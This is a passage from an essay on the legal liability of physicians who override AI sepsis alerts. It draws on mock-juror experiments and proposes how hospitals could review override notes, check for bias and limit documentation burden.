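Lawsuits over medical AI are still few, so researchers have tested mock jurors. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) describes an experiment in which about 2,000 US adults each read one of four versions of a story about a physician choosing a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI tool recommended either the standard dose or one five times as high, the physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision. The analysis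 used the 1,356 people who passed the comprehension and other checks.

Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The physicians stood in for court-appointed experts. The table gives the average ratings. The paper prints one of them as 60.07, evidently a misprint for 6.07.

| AI advice and physician's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
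|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Nonstandard dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

Participants judged a physician most harshly for rejecting advice that matched standard care. Rejecting such advice worsened US adults' ratings of the physician by 1.9 points in 2020 and 0.7 in 2023, though the two studies recruited people through different companies and worded the question slightly differently. When the advice departed from standard care, rejecting it made little difference to the ratings.

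An override of a sepsis alert could fall into either category. If a patient probably has sepsis, an alert calling for antibiotics matches standard care, and overriding it looks worst. If infection is unlikely and the patient is not in shock, the alert departs from standard care. The physician's note can show jurors which situation applied. This is an inference from a cancer case in which participants heard neither the physician's reasons nor any expert testimony.

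Experiments about radiologists more closely resemble the case of a dismissed alert. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a test with more than 1,300 people, some of whom read about a radiologist who missed bleeding in the brain. Just over 56% sided with the patient when the story involved no AI, 50% when the AI had also missed the bleeding, and nearly 75% when the AI had found it.

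Jurors became more lenient when they learned that the software makes mistakes. In the version where both the doctor and the software had missed the bleeding, telling participants how often the software's negative results were wrong cut the share who sided with the patient from a half to a third. The equivalent figure for a dismissed sepsis alert is the share of alerts that are false, which was 88% for the older Epic model at Michigan. A defense lawyer would want the jury to hear that figure, but the physician should not record it as the reason for the override because it is not specific to that patient.

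An independent first look may also help. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a 2026 experiment in which 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a bleed that AI had flagged. Nearly 75% found a breach of duty when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI result, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after. The study cannot show how much of the difference came from the independent opinion and how much from the second look. A physician who examined the patient before a sepsis alert and again after it should record both examinations. A majority still found a breach after two readings, though, so good records reduce the legal risk without removing it.

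### How hospitals can use the records

A hospital can review a few hundred override notes together to see whether staff override safely, since a single note explains only one decision. A limited search found no study of hospitals that review overrides systematically, so the method below is a proposal.

The hospital would first search for overridden alerts followed within two days by new antibiotics, a positive culture, transfer to intensive care or death. Reviewers would read those charts and a random sample of the other overrides, because sepsis that nobody investigated may not be followed by any of these events. To limit hindsight bias, they should judge each override using only the information available at the time, before learning the outcome.

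Hospitals can check clinicians' estimates by counting how many patients turned out to have had sepsis when the alert was overridden. For 1,000 overrides at an estimated 3% chance of sepsis, that number should rarely fall outside 19 to 41. Sixty cases would mean that staff were underestimating the risk. The count is a poor test of individual physicians because they have too few overrides. A physician with 40 would expect about one case, but would have three or more about one time in eight by chance. Reviewers should therefore judge that physician by the quality of the checks, not by the number of cases.

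Reasons that recur across many notes can point to a fault in the system:

| Repeated reason | Possible fault | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| "Blood pressure normal on repeat", mostly on one ward | Faulty cuff, or readings under the wrong name | Test the equipment and watch how staff enter readings |
| "Creatinine always this high" | Software assumes a normal starting value | Ask the manufacturer about using earlier results |
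| "Antibiotics already started" | Alert reacts to the team's own orders | Consider a different message after the first orders |
| "Usual pain crisis" | Model unsuited to sickle cell disease, or staff too ready to dismiss these patients | Count later sepsis in this group before changing the alert |

If the hospital silenced alerts for the patients in the last row because staff often override those alerts, it could build a prejudice into the system's settings. Comparing missed cases by group would also help the hospital meet its duty under Section 1557.

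Reviewers then need to tell staff what they found. A physician who never learns that a patient developed sepsis after an overridden alert cannot correct the habit behind the mistake, and a nurse who reports a faulty reading ten times without an answer may stop reporting. Sometimes reviewers will find that the alert is not worth keeping. UC Davis Health piloted a chest sensor that sent nurses vague warnings about vital signs, and dropped it after about a year. The hospital told Scientific American that the alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring, and a nurse there said that staff had noticed the sickest patients' decline much sooner than the sensor did.

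Hospitals can also say openly that they expect overrides. Partners HealthCare, now Mass General Brigham, warned staff in its *PHS Sepsis Best Practice Alert (BPA) Criteria and Logic* that its alerts "will still certainly flag some patients" without sepsis. Such a warning makes it harder to treat disagreement with an alert as a violation in itself.

### The cost of writing it down

Clinicians can fairly object that they already spend too long on records. At Michigan's rate of about 22 first alerts a day, a two-minute note for each would take about 45 minutes a day across the whole hospital. That seems manageable, but repeat alerts would multiply it, so a repeat alert with nothing new should need only "rechecked, no change since 10:55". The Betsy Lehman Center, a patient-safety agency in Massachusetts, points out that badly timed or badly calibrated alerts add to the burden on staff, and the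 better remedy is to fix them.

The objection about defensive treatment is harder to answer. If accepting an alert takes one click and overriding it requires writing six lines, the form encourages clinicians to give antibiotics, as does fear of lawsuits. Psychiatrists interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* worried about being blamed when their own assessment contradicts a software warning. Grayson Baird, a co-author of both radiology experiments, told Penn State that such incentives lead to extra tests, which make patients anxious and add to costs that everyone shares.

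Defensive treatment can do more harm than good even when it protects the physician, as in the earlier example of 100 patients with a 3% chance of sepsis. Yet the mock jurors in the chemotherapy studies were more forgiving when a physician harmed a patient by following standard advice than by rejecting it, and a good note cannot fully correct that imbalance.

Hospitals can at least avoid adding to the pressure to accept alerts. They can ask clinicians for a reason when they accept an alert and start antibiotics, as well as when they override one, so that both choices take similar effort. They should not rank physicians by how often they override, because physicians could most easily improve their rank by treating patients who do not need antibiotics.
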